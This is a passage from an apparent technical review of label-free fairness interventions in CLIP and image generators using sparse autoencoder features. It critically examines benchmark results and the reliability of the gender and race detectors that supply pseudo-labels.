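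Yalavarthi and colleagues do not report how often CLIP's gender groups were correct, although they could have checked them against CelebA's gender labels. The two versions of TIE offer some indirect evidence. Removing the labels did not lower TIE's score on CelebA, but lowered it by 10 to 17 points on Waterbirds. This suggests that an image-text model can replace gender labels for clear celebrity portraits, but that doing so is much riskier for an attribute as varied as "water background". These results are little evidence of how well such a model would work for race, or for people at the edge of a crowded photograph.

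#### How much the ranking contributes

DIAL edits only photographs that it flags as possibly biased. It records CLIP's prediction of each photograph's hair colour and flags the photograph if the closest class average or the photograph's nearest neighbours indicate a different colour. On CelebA, the chosen settings replace each class average with the vector of the class prompt. Comparing a photograph with those vectors repeats CLIP's original prediction, so only the neighbours can cause a photograph to be flagged. This step uses no information about gender and selects photographs whose hair colour is ambiguous to CLIP.

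Selecting which photographs to edit accounts for much of the improvement. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, editing every photograph raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 51.6%, while editing only the flagged ones raised it to 69.2%. On CelebA with ViT-B/32, accuracy for the worst group was 78.9% without editing, 81.7% with every photograph edited, and 83.4% with only the flagged ones edited. On CelebA with ViT-L/14, selection made little difference.

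The ranking rule made little difference on CelebA. When Yalavarthi and colleagues ranked features only by the cosine between their decoder direction and the gender prompt, worst-group accuracy was 82.8% on ViT-B/32 and 85.4% on ViT-L/14. With the full rule, it was 83.5% and 85.2%. The cosine rule uses no photographs, so CLIP's gender groups can't have contributed to its result.

DIAL+ uses no gender prompt and searches for features that can change CLIP's hair-colour prediction on the suspect photographs. It still came within 0.1 points of DIAL on both CelebA models. DIAL+ may be rediscovering the gender features, or it may be finding features for lighting or hair texture that happen to matter for the same photographs, and the benchmark score can't distinguish between these explanations.

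DIAL's benchmark scores are also a weak guide to which features it found, because of how it removes them. It projects the selected directions out of the vector, and the length of each direction has no effect on the result. DIAL's feature weights therefore only determine which features it excludes before the projection. If a feature for earrings is not excluded, DIAL removes it as thoroughly as a feature for gender.

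Yalavarthi and colleagues do not report two simple controls that would help. The first is removing randomly chosen features from the same flagged photographs. The second is ranking the features with CelebA's own gender labels while keeping everything else the same, which would measure how much the pseudo-labels worsen the results.

With a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of activations per batch of inputs, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 84.4%. This was almost as good as with the usual Matryoshka SAE, which learns to reconstruct its input at several levels of detail. On COVID-19, the BatchTopK SAE's worst-group accuracy was 20.7%, less than half that of unmodified CLIP. Training the SAE on the target dataset worked for CelebA, which has roughly 140,000 images. On Waterbirds, which has about 4,600, it raised worst-group accuracy to 49.3% but cut average accuracy from 83.7% to 75.2%.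 An auditor without labels could not directly detect such a failure.

DIAL also made retrieval fairer. On FairFace with ViT-L/14, MaxSkew fell from 0.30 to 0.11 for gender, from 0.61 to 0.32 for ethnicity and from 1.32 to 0.95 for age. For gender, this means the over-represented group's share of retrieved images fell from roughly 67% to 56%. These results matter because they cover three sensitive attributes and use human labels. However, Yalavarthi and colleagues ran their ablations only on classification.

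### SEM

Guimard and colleagues used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to write SEM's prompts. The prompts consist of 20 captions for each group, such as "A portrait of a man", and 328 neutral captions for comparison.

Before testing SEM, they asked whether an SAE separates gender from profession better than CLIP does. They combined 100 professions with 20 sentence templates and every gender or racial group, so that each profession appeared equally often with each group. A linear probe learned to recognise the profession. A second probe then tried to guess the group from the first probe's outputs alone. If the profession probe relied only on profession, the second probe would do no better than chance. The disentanglement score is

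$$D=1-\frac{\text{acc}_{b\leftarrow p}-\text{chance}}{\text{acc}_b-\text{chance}},$$

where $\text{acc}_{b\leftarrow p}$ is the second probe's accuracy and $\text{acc}_b$ is the accuracy of a probe that sees all the features. A score of 1 means that the profession outputs reveal nothing about the group. Guimard and colleagues list the accuracies, from which the scores follow:

| | Accuracy of second probe, CLIP | Accuracy of second probe, SAE | Score, CLIP | Score, SAE |
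|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, ViT-B/16 | 92.3% | 80.0% | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Gender, ViT-L/14 | 85.2% | 74.8% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Race, ViT-B/16 | 95.7% | 75.5% | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Race, ViT-L/14 | 94.9% | 71.0% | 0.06 | 0.34 |

The SAE improved the score by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6 for gender and 5.6 to 5.7 for race. The large factors for race partly reflect CLIP's very low starting scores. Even with the SAE, the second probe picked the correct racial group out of seven more than 70% of the time, when chance is 14%. The SAE also has 16,384 features, against 512 or 768 numbers in CLIP's vectors, so there are many more ways to predict profession without using gender. A random expansion to the same size would show how much of the improvement comes from size alone. The score measures the whole set of features, so it doesn't test whether SEM ranks the right ones first.

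#### Retrieval and classification

SEM's versions take different inputs. SEMb uses the captions about the groups and ranks features for a named attribute. SEMi isn't given the attribute. It takes ten paraphrases of the query, finds each feature's median activation across them, and damps features that seem irrelevant to the query. SEMbi combines the two.

Guimard and colleagues searched FairFace with stereotyped queries such as "a photo of a criminal" and measured the KL divergence of the top 500 pictures. The fourth row below comes from an ablation of SEMi that keeps the paraphrases and the SAE but damps no features. BendVLM, by Gerych and colleagues, needs labelled photographs.

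| | Gender, ViT-B/16 | Gender, ViT-L/14 | Race, ViT-B/16 | Race, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 0.139 | 0.114 | 0.237 | 0.244 |
| SEMb | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.231 | 0.194 |
| SEMi | 0.087 | 0.122 | 0.170 | 0.146 |
| SEMi without damping | 0.078 | 0.093 | 0.139 | 0.124 |
| BendVLM | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.106 |

SEMb improved all four, though barely for race on the smaller model. SEMi, which uses no information about gender or race, did better than SEMb on three of them, and SEMi without damping did best of the SEM versions on all four. So on this benchmark, paraphrasing the query and passing it through the SAE was enough to make retrieval fairer, and adjusting individual features made it slightly less fair. Guimard and colleagues don't report the equivalent control for SEMb, which would pass the query through the SAE without changing any feature, so some of SEMb's improvement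 may also come from the SAE's reconstruction.

On UTKFace, another set of labelled faces, SEMb did less well. It lowered the divergence only for gender on ViT-B/16, from 0.134 to 0.124, and raised it slightly in the other three cases. With two older ResNet CLIP models, it worked much better on FairFace, cutting the gender divergence from 0.170 to 0.041 on one and from 0.144 to 0.079 on the other. The choice of CLIP model evidently matters at least as much as the choice of method. On gender, all the label-free versions remain far behind BendVLM, which uses labelled photographs.

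The classification results are stronger evidence for the feature scores. SEMb raised worst-group accuracy for hair colour on CelebA from 61.2% to 70.9% with ViT-B/16 and from 78.0% to 82.4% with ViT-L/14. SEMi didn't improve on unmodified CLIP with either model. On Waterbirds, SEMb raised worst-group accuracy from 25.0% to 43.0% with ViT-B/16 and from 39.6% to 63.1% with ViT-L/14.

In the ablations, removing the part of SEM's formula that protects features relevant to the query lowered SEMb's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with ViT-B/16 from 43.3% to 8.1%. On CelebA, the same change made searches for stereotypes fairer, cutting the KL divergence from 0.240 to 0.110, but the share of pictures retrieved for hair-colour queries that had the right hair colour fell from 72.9% to 64.1%.

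The attribute part seems to matter less. When Guimard and colleagues dropped the specific score, which should exclude features for "person", worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 71.1% to 73.6% with ViT-B/16 and fell from 82.4% to 81.8% with ViT-L/14. An auditor reading the list of selected features, however, would care a lot about whether it included features for "person".

### DeBiasLens

An and colleagues use human labels to find their features, so DeBiasLens is a useful reference for what labelled selection achieves. They searched FairFace with CLIP ViT-B/16, using descriptions built from 29 adjectives, 41 occupations and 33 activities, plus 25 stereotypes. The table shows MaxSkew for gender in the top 1,000 pictures:

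| | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 0.219 | 0.335 | 0.198 | 0.325 |
| DeBiasLens on photographs | 0.142 | 0.215 | 0.200 | 0.183 |
| DeBiasLens on queries | 0.071 | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.081 |
| BendVLM | 0.108 | 0.102 | 0.098 | 0.091 |

With a larger CLIP model, editing the photographs worked better than editing the queries. An and colleagues also cut the average MaxSkew from 0.182 to 0.121 on two other image datasets, PATA and PAIRS.

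They then switched off random features instead of the chosen ones. In the strongest setting, where the SAE's reconstruction entirely replaces the original vector, this left a gender skew of 0.106, compared with 0.105 for switching off the gender features. The paper gives the starting skew as 0.188 in one table and 0.219 in another, but with either value, nearly all of the reduction came from something other than choosing gender features. Switching off age features left a smaller skew than switching off gender features, at 0.092.

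The SAE itself is the likely cause, because it was trained on face photographs and discards much of what it doesn't need to reconstruct a face. In the strongest setting, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNette, a set of ten easily recognised object classes, fell from 99.5% to 59.1%. As with the labelled rankings of Bărbălau and colleagues, retrieval may look fairer partly because it is less accurate. An and colleagues recommend a mix of 60% reconstruction and 40% original, which gave an ImageNette accuracy of 97.5%. In that setting too, random features did about as well (0.141) as gender features (0.139).

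The result was different for age and race. In the strongest setting, switching off age features left an age skew of 0.727, compared with 0.901 for random features, and switching off race features left a race skew of 0.435, compared with 0.576. Labelled selection therefore found features that affected age and race skew. For gender, anyone relying on a fairness score alone would have wrongly concluded that the ranking had an effect.

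Most of the information about gender also survived. A classifier could predict gender with 95.9% accuracy from the original vectors, 95.2% from the recommended blend and 92.7% from the pure reconstruction. An and colleagues argue that the SAE spreads the remaining information over different features for different photographs, so that no single direction separates men from women. That may be true of the exact geometry, but one classifier could still predict gender correctly more than 90% of the time.

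#### Models that answer questions about pictures

An and colleagues also edited the image encoders of InternVL2-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, two models that answer questions about pictures. One test uses yes-or-no questions about a person's skills, character or suitability for a job, and measures the share on which the model answers "yes" significantly more often for one gender. With the recommended blend, DeBiasLens reduced this share by 40% to 50% on InternVL2. On LLaVA, it reduced the share from 0.62 to 0.50, while the score on MME, a test of general ability, rose from 1,440 to 1,454. Using only the reconstruction reduced the share to 0.41 but lowered the MME score to 1,152.

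Another test, SBBench, includes questions that can't be answered from the picture, so the right answer is "cannot be determined". With gender features switched off, InternVL2's accuracy rose from 83.8% to 86.7% on questions about gender and from 43.1% to 47.5% on questions about age. The supplement lists the results for switching off age features. Across two settings and two ways of marking the answers, seven of the eight accuracies match those for gender features to the second decimal place. Either the choice of features made practically no difference, or the same numbers ended up in both tables by mistake. Neither possibility supports the claim that these features work separately for each attribute in InternVL2.

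### Image generators

Image generators have no fixed set of images to label, so researchers generate images and use a classifier to assign each one to a group. Shi and colleagues tested DiffLens on P2, which generates celebrity faces, and on Stable Diffusion, with prompts about four occupations. They measured the fairness discrepancy, which is the Euclidean distance between the groups' actual shares and equal shares. For two groups, this is $\sqrt2$ times the distance of either share from one half, so a discrepancy of 0.226 corresponds to a split of 66 to 34.

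On P2, DiffLens reduced the discrepancy for gender from 0.226 to 0.002, for age from 0.592 to 0.401 and for race from 0.718 to 0.447. On Stable Diffusion, the gender discrepancy fell from 0.564 to 0.046, which corresponds to a change from about a 90/10 split to about 53/47. The age discrepancy fell from 0.752 to 0.049, and the race discrepancy only from 0.558 to 0.401.

DiffLens has the best ablation of the ranking step in any of these benchmarks. Shi and colleagues kept the SAE but chose the features with the strongest activations, instead of those to which their classifier attributed gender. This gave a discrepancy of 0.303, worse than that of the unmodified P2. Applying attribution to the model's ordinary neurons instead of SAE features gave 0.072 but damaged image quality. Choosing features by their link to gender therefore made a large difference for a generator, even though a face classifier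 supplied the gender groups.

The near-perfect score of 0.002 is harder to interpret. DiffLens has a strength setting that can move P2's output almost all the way from men to women. If a set of features shifts the balance smoothly, some value of that setting will produce equal numbers of each, whether the features represent gender or only things correlated with it. Latent Editing, an older method without an SAE, scored 0.003. Better evidence that DiffLens found suitable features is that other attributes, such as smiles and glasses, stayed the same in the pictures that Shi and colleagues show. Image quality also held up. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), the usual measure, compares generated images with a reference set. It improved from 33.4 to 31.9, where lower is better.

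#### A rival without an SAE

Debias Anything uses text prompts instead of a list of features. d'Audiffret and colleagues train a small adapter network to use the generator's internal activity to predict how SigLIP 2, an image-text model similar to CLIP, would encode the finished picture. They train the adapter once per generator, without labels, and can then use it for any attribute they can describe.

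To steer gender, the method compares the adapter's prediction with the vectors for sentences about men and women while the picture is still noisy. An algorithm then assigns each picture in a batch to a group so that the batch meets the target shares, choosing the group the picture is already closest to where possible. The generator nudges each picture toward its assigned group at every step. A second term counteracts the tendency of these nudges to make the faces look alike.

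On Stable Diffusion, in the same set-up that Shi and colleagues used, d'Audiffret and colleagues compare the discrepancies as follows:

| | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 |
| Debias Anything | 0.200 | 0.206 | 0.195 |

DiffLens did better than Debias Anything on gender and age but worse on race. d'Audiffret and colleagues attribute DiffLens's lead to its use of labelled images to locate the relevant features. But for Stable Diffusion those labels were only words in the prompts, so the comparison doesn't show that human annotation caused the lead.

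On the face generator P2, Debias Anything scored 0.008 for both gender and race. Balancing Act, which learns from labelled examples of the generator's activity, scored 0.043 for gender and 0.182 for race. Debias Anything's prompts also worked for red hair, which the training set does not label. However, steering glasses in another face generator also changed the gender balance, and male nurses remained hard to produce because Stable Diffusion rarely generates them.

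Debias Anything may make an SAE unnecessary for someone who only wants balanced pictures. It is much less useful to an auditor who wants to know what the generator represents, because it produces no features to inspect.

### When a detector grades its own work

When the same classifier is used to help select features and to count the results, the evaluation can miss the classifier's errors. Suppose a generator produces 80 men with short hair and 20 women with long hair, and the classifier classifies gender by hair length, which leads the researcher to select a hair feature. Strengthening that feature gives 30 of the men long hair, so the classifier now counts 50 women and the measured discrepancy is zero. A person looking at the pictures would still count 80 men, for a discrepancy of 0.42.

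Using a different classifier as the judge helps only if it doesn't also rely on hair. Where they have labels, d'Audiffret and colleagues correct their counts for the classifier's error rates, but this wouldn't help in the example, because the classifier made no mistakes on the original 100 pictures and errs only after the edit. The 0.008 for race on P2 has no such correction because the dataset has no race labels. D'Audiffret and colleagues acknowledge that their results are only as good as the classifiers they use.

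With little effort, people could label 400 of the generated pictures and estimate the gender balance to within about five percentage points. That would be precise enough to reveal the error in the example, but not to confirm a discrepancy of 0.002.

The final scores for DIAL, SEM and DeBiasLens avoid this problem because they use the annotators' labels in CelebA and FairFace. DIAL's search for settings is still circular, because CLIP judges the edits. Yalavarthi and colleagues also chose the ranges of settings to search, which varied by dataset and model. If they adjusted those ranges after seeing labelled results, the labels would have influenced a method described as not using them. They don't explain in the paper how they chose the ranges.

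### Why DIAL may have worked where CLIP-score correlation failed

DIAL and the ranking that Bărbălau and colleagues built from CLIP scores both use CLIP to find gender features. On FairFace, DIAL made retrieval much fairer, while encoder projection with the CLIP-score ranking made it less fair. The experiments differ in at least eight ways:

| | CLIP-score correlation | DIAL |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP model on FairFace | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14, trained on other data |
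| Score | Similarity to single prompts | Match to a prompt against its negation |
| What the rule ranks | Preactivations | Activations, weighted by direction |
| Number of features | 16 | Varies with the attribute |
| Directions removed | Encoder weights | Decoder directions |
| Strength of removal | Full | Partial, 50% to 60% on CelebA |
| Photographs edited | All | Those suspected of bias |
| Choice of settings | Fixed in advance | Search for equal similarity to "male" and "female" |

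The choice of CLIP model is a likely cause of the differing results. Gerych and colleagues found that Orth-Proj made FairFace retrieval less fair for gender on ViT-B/16 but fairer on a version of ViT-L/14, and Guimard and colleagues reproduced this reversal. DIAL's FairFace test used a ViT-L/14 model, not ViT-B/16, where prompt-based removal is known to make retrieval less fair.

The removal step probably matters too. On CelebA, retrieval became slightly fairer when Bărbălau and colleagues used the CLIP-score ranking and removed decoder directions, which DIAL also removes. DIAL's search for settings also gave it some protection that the CLIP-score ranking lacked.

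The ranking rule could still be part of the explanation, since comparing a prompt with its negation cancels some of what all photographs of people share. But the choice of ranking rule made little difference on CelebA, so there is little reason to think it is the main part. To find out, researchers could run DIAL on FairFace with ViT-B/16, once with its own ranking and once with the CLIP-score correlations, keeping the SAE, photographs and strength of removal the same. If both rankings made retrieval less fair, the CLIP model would be the more likely cause, whereas if only the CLIP-score correlations did, the ranking rule would be more likely.

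## Audits of the attribute detectors

Current detectors rarely get gender wrong on a clear photograph of one face. They make many more mistakes when the face is small, hidden or missing, and when the attribute is race or age. Published accuracy figures also tend to be higher than an auditor would get on scraped photographs, because many tests leave out the pictures that are hardest to label.

### Errors by group

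The best-known audit of gender classifiers is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who tested products from major vendors. They found near-perfect accuracy on lighter-skinned men but error rates above 30% on darker-skinned women, as *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) recounts. A follow-up in 2019 found that the vendors had narrowed the gap substantially.

A gap like this can create a false association. Suppose a sample has equal numbers of women and men, half of each darker-skinned, and a detector labels 30% of the darker-skinned women as men and everyone else correctly, making it 92.5% accurate overall. A feature for dark skin is uncorrelated with gender in this sample but has a correlation of 0.15 with being labelled a man.

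Smaller gaps remain in newer models. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) tested fine-tuned versions of CLIP on gender in FairFace. The overall AUC was above 98%, but about 95% for Black faces and 99.8% for White ones. The models therefore ranked a random man and a random woman in the wrong order about 5% of the time if both were Black, and 0.2% of the time if both were White.

The image features probably contain the information needed to avoid such errors. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) trained simple classifiers on the image features of CLIP and similar models, using labelled faces from the AgeDB dataset. Most reached about 99.9% accuracy on gender. An auditor without labels can't train such a classifier and has to rely on text prompts, which may extract the same information less well.

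Multimodal language models, which give written answers to questions about a picture, can fail much more badly. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) tested six that fill in a masked answer step by step instead of writing it word by word. On FairFace, accuracy fell to nearly zero for underrepresented racial groups, and gender errors were skewed in opposite directions in different model families. If a detector almost never recognises a group, its pseudo-labels for that group are nearly empty, and no ranking rule can recover the group's features from them.

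### Clear faces and harder pictures

Generated images can be used to test detectors without hand labelling, because the prompt supplies the expected answer. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) used prompts such as "a group of three Black women" and checked three detectors on the resulting faces. The FairFace classifier and zero-shot CLIP matched the prompt on gender more than 99% of the time and on race 95% to 96% of the time. DeepFace, another face classifier, matched it 93% and 88% of the time. This is an easy test, though, because a generator asked for a Black woman tends to produce an unmistakable example.

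*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) checked whether facial expression misleads a classifier. Across six emotions, the classifier correctly identified at least 97% of the faces of each gender and confused Asian and White faces at most 2% of the time. The paper uses these results to defend its audit of image generators, in which between 23% and 81% of the images would have to change race to match the reference population. Errors of 2% or 3% can't explain differences that large. An auditor who ranks features can't rely on this defence, because even rare errors can change the ranking if they correlate with a cue such as hair length.

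A detector's accuracy on clear faces is also a poor guide to how it handles other pictures. Researchers who audit image generators often use CLIP or a question-answering model to assign people to groups, according to the survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026). Some of them have reported 98% or 99% agreement with human labels. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, tested seven such detectors on 6,000 images from three generators. Two annotators labelled every image but couldn't determine a gender in 12.5% of them, because the picture showed several people, nobody, or somebody from behind.

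CLIP was the most accurate of the seven detectors at recognising gender, but its estimate of the generators' bias was about seven times further from the truth than the FairFace detector's. CLIP alone was poor at filtering out unusable pictures. It assigns a gender even to a picture of an empty room, which a detector that looks for a face first can skip.

Lyu and colleagues also tested a version of CLIP that rejects an image when the score for the predicted gender is below 90%. This version rejected 80.9% of the clear images and overestimated one generator's bias by 27%. The small number of images left per prompt may explain part of the overestimate. The bias score averages $|n_m-n_f|/(n_m+n_f)$ over prompts, where $n_m$ and $n_f$ are the numbers of men and women. For a generator that produces men and women with equal probability, the expected score is 0.18 with 20 images per prompt and 0.375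 with four.

*FairGen* (Kang, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses InstructBLIP, a question-answering model, to evaluate its method for balancing image generators. In a comparison on 100 images, InstructBLIP matched crowd workers' labels for gender on 87% of the images, for age on 83% and for race on 78%.

Kang and colleagues consider this good enough. With only 100 images, however, the true accuracy for gender could be anywhere from about 80% to 94%, and they don't report errors by group. The judge might have mistaken women for men in all 13 gender errors. If it instead misclassifies men and women at the same rate, it makes a skewed generator look more balanced than it is. For example, it would count a set of 100 men as 87 men and 13 women.

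The lower accuracy is probably due to harder pictures as well as a weaker detector. The prompts in FairGen's benchmark describe scenes, such as a labourer laying bricks, so the face may be small or turned away. An auditor's scraped photographs are likely to look more like these scenes than like studio portraits.

### How far annotators agree

All these audits treat somebody's judgement as the truth, and people disagree about some attributes far more than about others. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two annotators independently label 1,000 CelebA photographs for all 40 of the dataset's attributes. The table compares their disagreements with the accuracy of a classifier that Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained on CelebA's labels:

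| Attribute | Disagreements in 1,000 photographs | Classifier's match with CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 23 | 98.4% |
| Gray hair | 37 | 97.7% |
| Blond hair | 101 | 95.2% |
| Young | 169 | 85.6% |
| Attractive | 377 | 80.3% |
| Oval face | 466 | 70.9% |

For "young", the classifier matches CelebA's labels about as often as the two annotators match each other, so a better classifier might not help much. For "attractive", it matches CelebA's labels 80% of the time, while the annotators agreed on only 62% of the photographs. The classifier has evidently learned how the company that labelled CelebA judges attractiveness, so high accuracy on a subjective attribute can mean that a detector reproduces one group's taste.

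CelebA's labels also contain mistakes. *MAAD-Face* (2020) puts their average accuracy over all attributes at 85%. When Wu and colleagues compared the gender labels with a consensus of two annotators, they found errors in 4.2% of the photographs labelled male and only 0.18% of the rest. This asymmetry matters for small groups such as blond men, on which worst-group accuracy for hair colour may depend. Of 10,000 photographs labelled male, about 420 would show women. If a quarter of those women are blond, and only 200 of the 10,000 photographs are labelled "blond", roughly half of the supposed blond men are women.

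Zhang and colleagues used annotator disagreement to decide which attributes their classifier could measure reliably. They trained image generators on CelebA without any prompts, then compared how often each attribute appeared in real and generated faces. If every classifier score $x$ in the generated set is higher by $\delta$, the share of faces above the threshold $\tau$ changes by

$$\int_{\tau-\delta}^{\tau} f(x)\,dx\approx\delta f(\tau),$$

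where $f$ is the density of scores among real faces. When many faces lie close to the threshold, a small shift moves many of them across it.

They called an attribute "spectrum-based" if the density at the threshold was above 0.01, a cut-off they chose because it grouped attributes much as the annotators' disagreements did. "Young" counts as spectrum-based, but "male" doesn't. Measured shares differed between real and generated faces by an average of 3.25 percentage points for spectrum-based attributes and 0.71 points for the others. The grouping depends partly on the classifier, since blond hair moved to the other group when they switched classifiers.

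When an auditor applies a detector to a new image collection, a slight change in lighting or image quality could switch many people's labels between old and young but hardly affect their gender labels. Continuous age scores avoid the cutoff between old and young, although they may still shift.

Zhang and colleagues also turned CelebA's attributes into questions for Llama 3.2-Vision, an 11-billion-parameter multimodal model. It averaged 77.4% and scored below 70% on "young". In a set of CelebA duplicates that Wu and colleagues collected, about 74% of the photographs are labelled "young", so answering "young" every time would probably have done better.

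### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

Researchers have trained versions of CLIP on LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned web pictures. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues labelled the perceived gender and race of almost everyone visible in those pictures. LAION-400M resembles the auditor's million photographs more closely than CelebA does.

An object detector first drew a box around each person. Boxes less than 30 pixels on a side were discarded because, below that size, automatic gender labels matched human ones less than 90% of the time. This left about 200 million boxes.

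For gender, the researchers used three multimodal models to label 3 million boxes: InternVL3-2B, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-1.6-7B. Each model could label a box as only men, only women, both or unclear, and the prompt told it to choose "unclear" unless it was sure. All three models agreed on 73% of the boxes. The researchers drew 25,000 boxes for each label, nearly all from those with unanimous labels, and trained a smaller classifier on most of this sample. They then used the classifier to label the whole dataset.

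The detector was right on 97.2% of the held-out boxes, but those came from the same selection as the training boxes, so the test omits most of the pictures on which the three models disagreed. Its accuracy was 95% on Phase and 90% on FACET, two datasets with human labels. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the lower figure to mistakes in FACET's labels, since several other models disagreed with those labels about as often. Models that share an error would also disagree with the labels at similar rates, but the researchers inspected the disagreements and found some labels that looked wrong.

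#### Race and the effect of requiring agreement

For race, they first searched the captions for country names and ethnic terms, and took a million boxes for each of seven groups. They kept a box only if all three models chose the group that the caption suggested. This kept 33.5% of the boxes for the Black group but only 2.7% for the Latino group. Some of that loss is reasonable, because a caption that mentions Mexico may describe a Canadian tourist there.

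A classifier trained on 20,000 boxes per category, including an "unclear" one, reached 87.3% accuracy on the test set:

| Category | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| East Asian | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Latino | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| South Asian | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Southeast Asian | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| White | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Unclear | 0.76 | 0.83 |

The classifier does about as well on Latino people as on Black people, even though the three models' labels rarely matched for Latino people. The likely reason is that the test includes only the 2.7% of Latino people who passed the filter, and their appearance fits what all three models associate with the label. The recall of 0.91 on them is therefore little evidence of how well the classifier would do on the other 97.3%.

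Two people then labelled 648 images chosen to cover all the predicted groups. On race, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.638 between the classifier and a person, and was 0.654 between the two people, so the classifier agreed with a person almost as well as the two people agreed with each other. Both values are far below 1, which would mean perfect agreement. No detector could match both people on every image, because they often disagreed about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East Asian or Southeast Asian.

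If the 648 images in the check were spread evenly over the categories, each category had about 80, which leaves a margin of error of around nine percentage points on any group's accuracy. The researchers chose images by their predicted label, so the check is better for measuring how often a label is right than for measuring how many members of a group the classifier missed.

The classifier never confused men with women in this sample. But when a person was mostly hidden and the annotators chose "unclear", it sometimes assigned a gender anyway, apparently from the person's clothes. For an auditor this is the most important error in the study, because it identifies a cue the classifier seems to use. Labels based on clothing will make features for dresses and neckties rank higher for gender.

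#### From the labels to features

Girrbach and colleagues then trained 24 SAEs on vectors of machine-written descriptions of each person, and used their labels to calculate how often each feature fired for each combination of gender and race. They matched the features to a list of topics. The topics most associated with South Asian men included kabaddi and cricket, and those most associated with Middle Eastern women included Islam.

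The researchers note that such regional topics are partly expected, because they used country names to find the training pictures for race. Their classifier may have learned to recognise regional dress and settings along with faces, in which case features for these would rank too high. Matching features to topics also introduced errors. For example, the programming language Java appeared among the topics for Southeast Asians because the captions mentioned the island of Java.

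### Detectors for text

None of these error rates applies to text, where the cues are different. A pronoun usually identifies the gender of the person a text is about, but gives no information about the author. A language model often has to infer an author's race or age mainly from topic, vocabulary and dialect.

Suppose a detector labels authors as Black if they write in African American English. It would miss Black authors who write in standard English, and these may be the majority in a collection of professional biographies. It would also mislabel authors of other races who use the dialect. Ranking features by these labels would then put a feature for the dialect above a feature for race. To detect this problem, an auditor has to measure the detector's errors separately for each combination of race and dialect. The true labels have to come from authors reporting their own race, because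 annotators reading the same texts would rely on the same cues as the detector.

### Can a photograph show gender or race?

Critics of demographic classifiers object that nobody can read gender identity or race from appearance. Gender identity is a person's own sense of their gender, which clothes and faces don't determine. Race has no basis in genetic variation, and the usual categories mix skin colour, ancestry and nationality. A classifier will therefore misgender some people and leave out those who fit no category, and later researchers may treat its categories as natural.

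Girrbach and colleagues accept all of this, but reply that people still perceive race and gender and act on those perceptions, and that models learn them from pictures and captions. To check whether a dataset links people who look Middle Eastern with crime, a researcher needs to know which people in it look Middle Eastern. In LAION-400M, people labelled Middle Eastern appeared alongside crime-related words about three times as often as expected from their share of the dataset.

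The two arguments apply to different uses, so they don't conflict. The reply covers audits of how a model treats people's appearance, with results reported for whole groups. An auditor who looks for gender features in CLIP is usually doing this kind of audit, and should call the result a feature for perceived gender.

The objection applies to any use that requires a fact about a particular person, such as surveillance or commercial profiling. Girrbach and colleagues rule out using their labels for either. The objection also applies to questions that require self-reported gender or race, such as how a model treats transgender people.

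The reply also leaves open whose perception counts. The kappa between two annotators was 0.654, so whether someone is "perceived as Latino" depends partly on the annotator. The choice of categories is a further limit. In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026) look for innocent-sounding prompts that make image generators depict mostly one group. They acknowledge that they depend on external classifiers, and they restrict their study to male or female and white or black. Adding a non-binary category wouldn't easily fix this restriction, since annotators gave that label to fewer than 1% of the people in FACET.

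### Requiring agreement between detectors

Keeping only the people on whom several detectors agree makes the labels more accurate, but may not improve the ranking. Suppose three detectors each mislabel 10% of people. If their errors are independent, they agree on 73% of people and mislabel only one in 730 of those.

Now suppose half of each detector's errors come from a shared cue such as hair length, so that all three mislabel the same 5% of people, and the other errors are independent. The three detectors then agree on 86% of people and are wrong about 5.8% of those. Requiring agreement removes almost all the independent errors, which don't change the order of the features, but keeps the shared errors, which do.

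High agreement between detectors is weak evidence that their labels are safe to use. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering* reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94 for its three detectors on race and gender, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the generated faces were easy to classify, and alpha would also be high if the detectors shared a cue. Agreement is stronger evidence when the detectors use different parts of the image. An auditor could pair a classifier given only the face, cropped to exclude hair, with one given the whole image.

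### Letting the detector abstain

A detector with an "unclear" label avoids assigning a gender to images without people, but it may use that label more often for some groups than for others. In LAION-400M, the race classifier labeled more than half of the boxes unclear. In its test set, about a quarter of the boxes it labeled unclear showed people for whom all three models and the caption had indicated the same race.

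It is not certain which group this excludes most. The classifier labelled White people in the test set "unclear" more often than other people. Over the whole dataset, however, its scores for "Black" and "unclear" tended to rise together, so it may also label many Black people "unclear". Girrbach and colleagues also considered accepting only confident predictions of race. This raised precision but also increased the share of people labelled White, and they kept the original predictions.

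Why a detector abstains matters as much as how often. Confidence thresholds tend to keep the people who look most stereotypical. Lyu and colleagues had better results with a filter that ignores gender and keeps a picture only if a face detector finds exactly one clear face. CLIP then classifies that face. The filter removed 83% of the unusable images and brought the estimated bias to within 0.5% to 1.2% of the true value.

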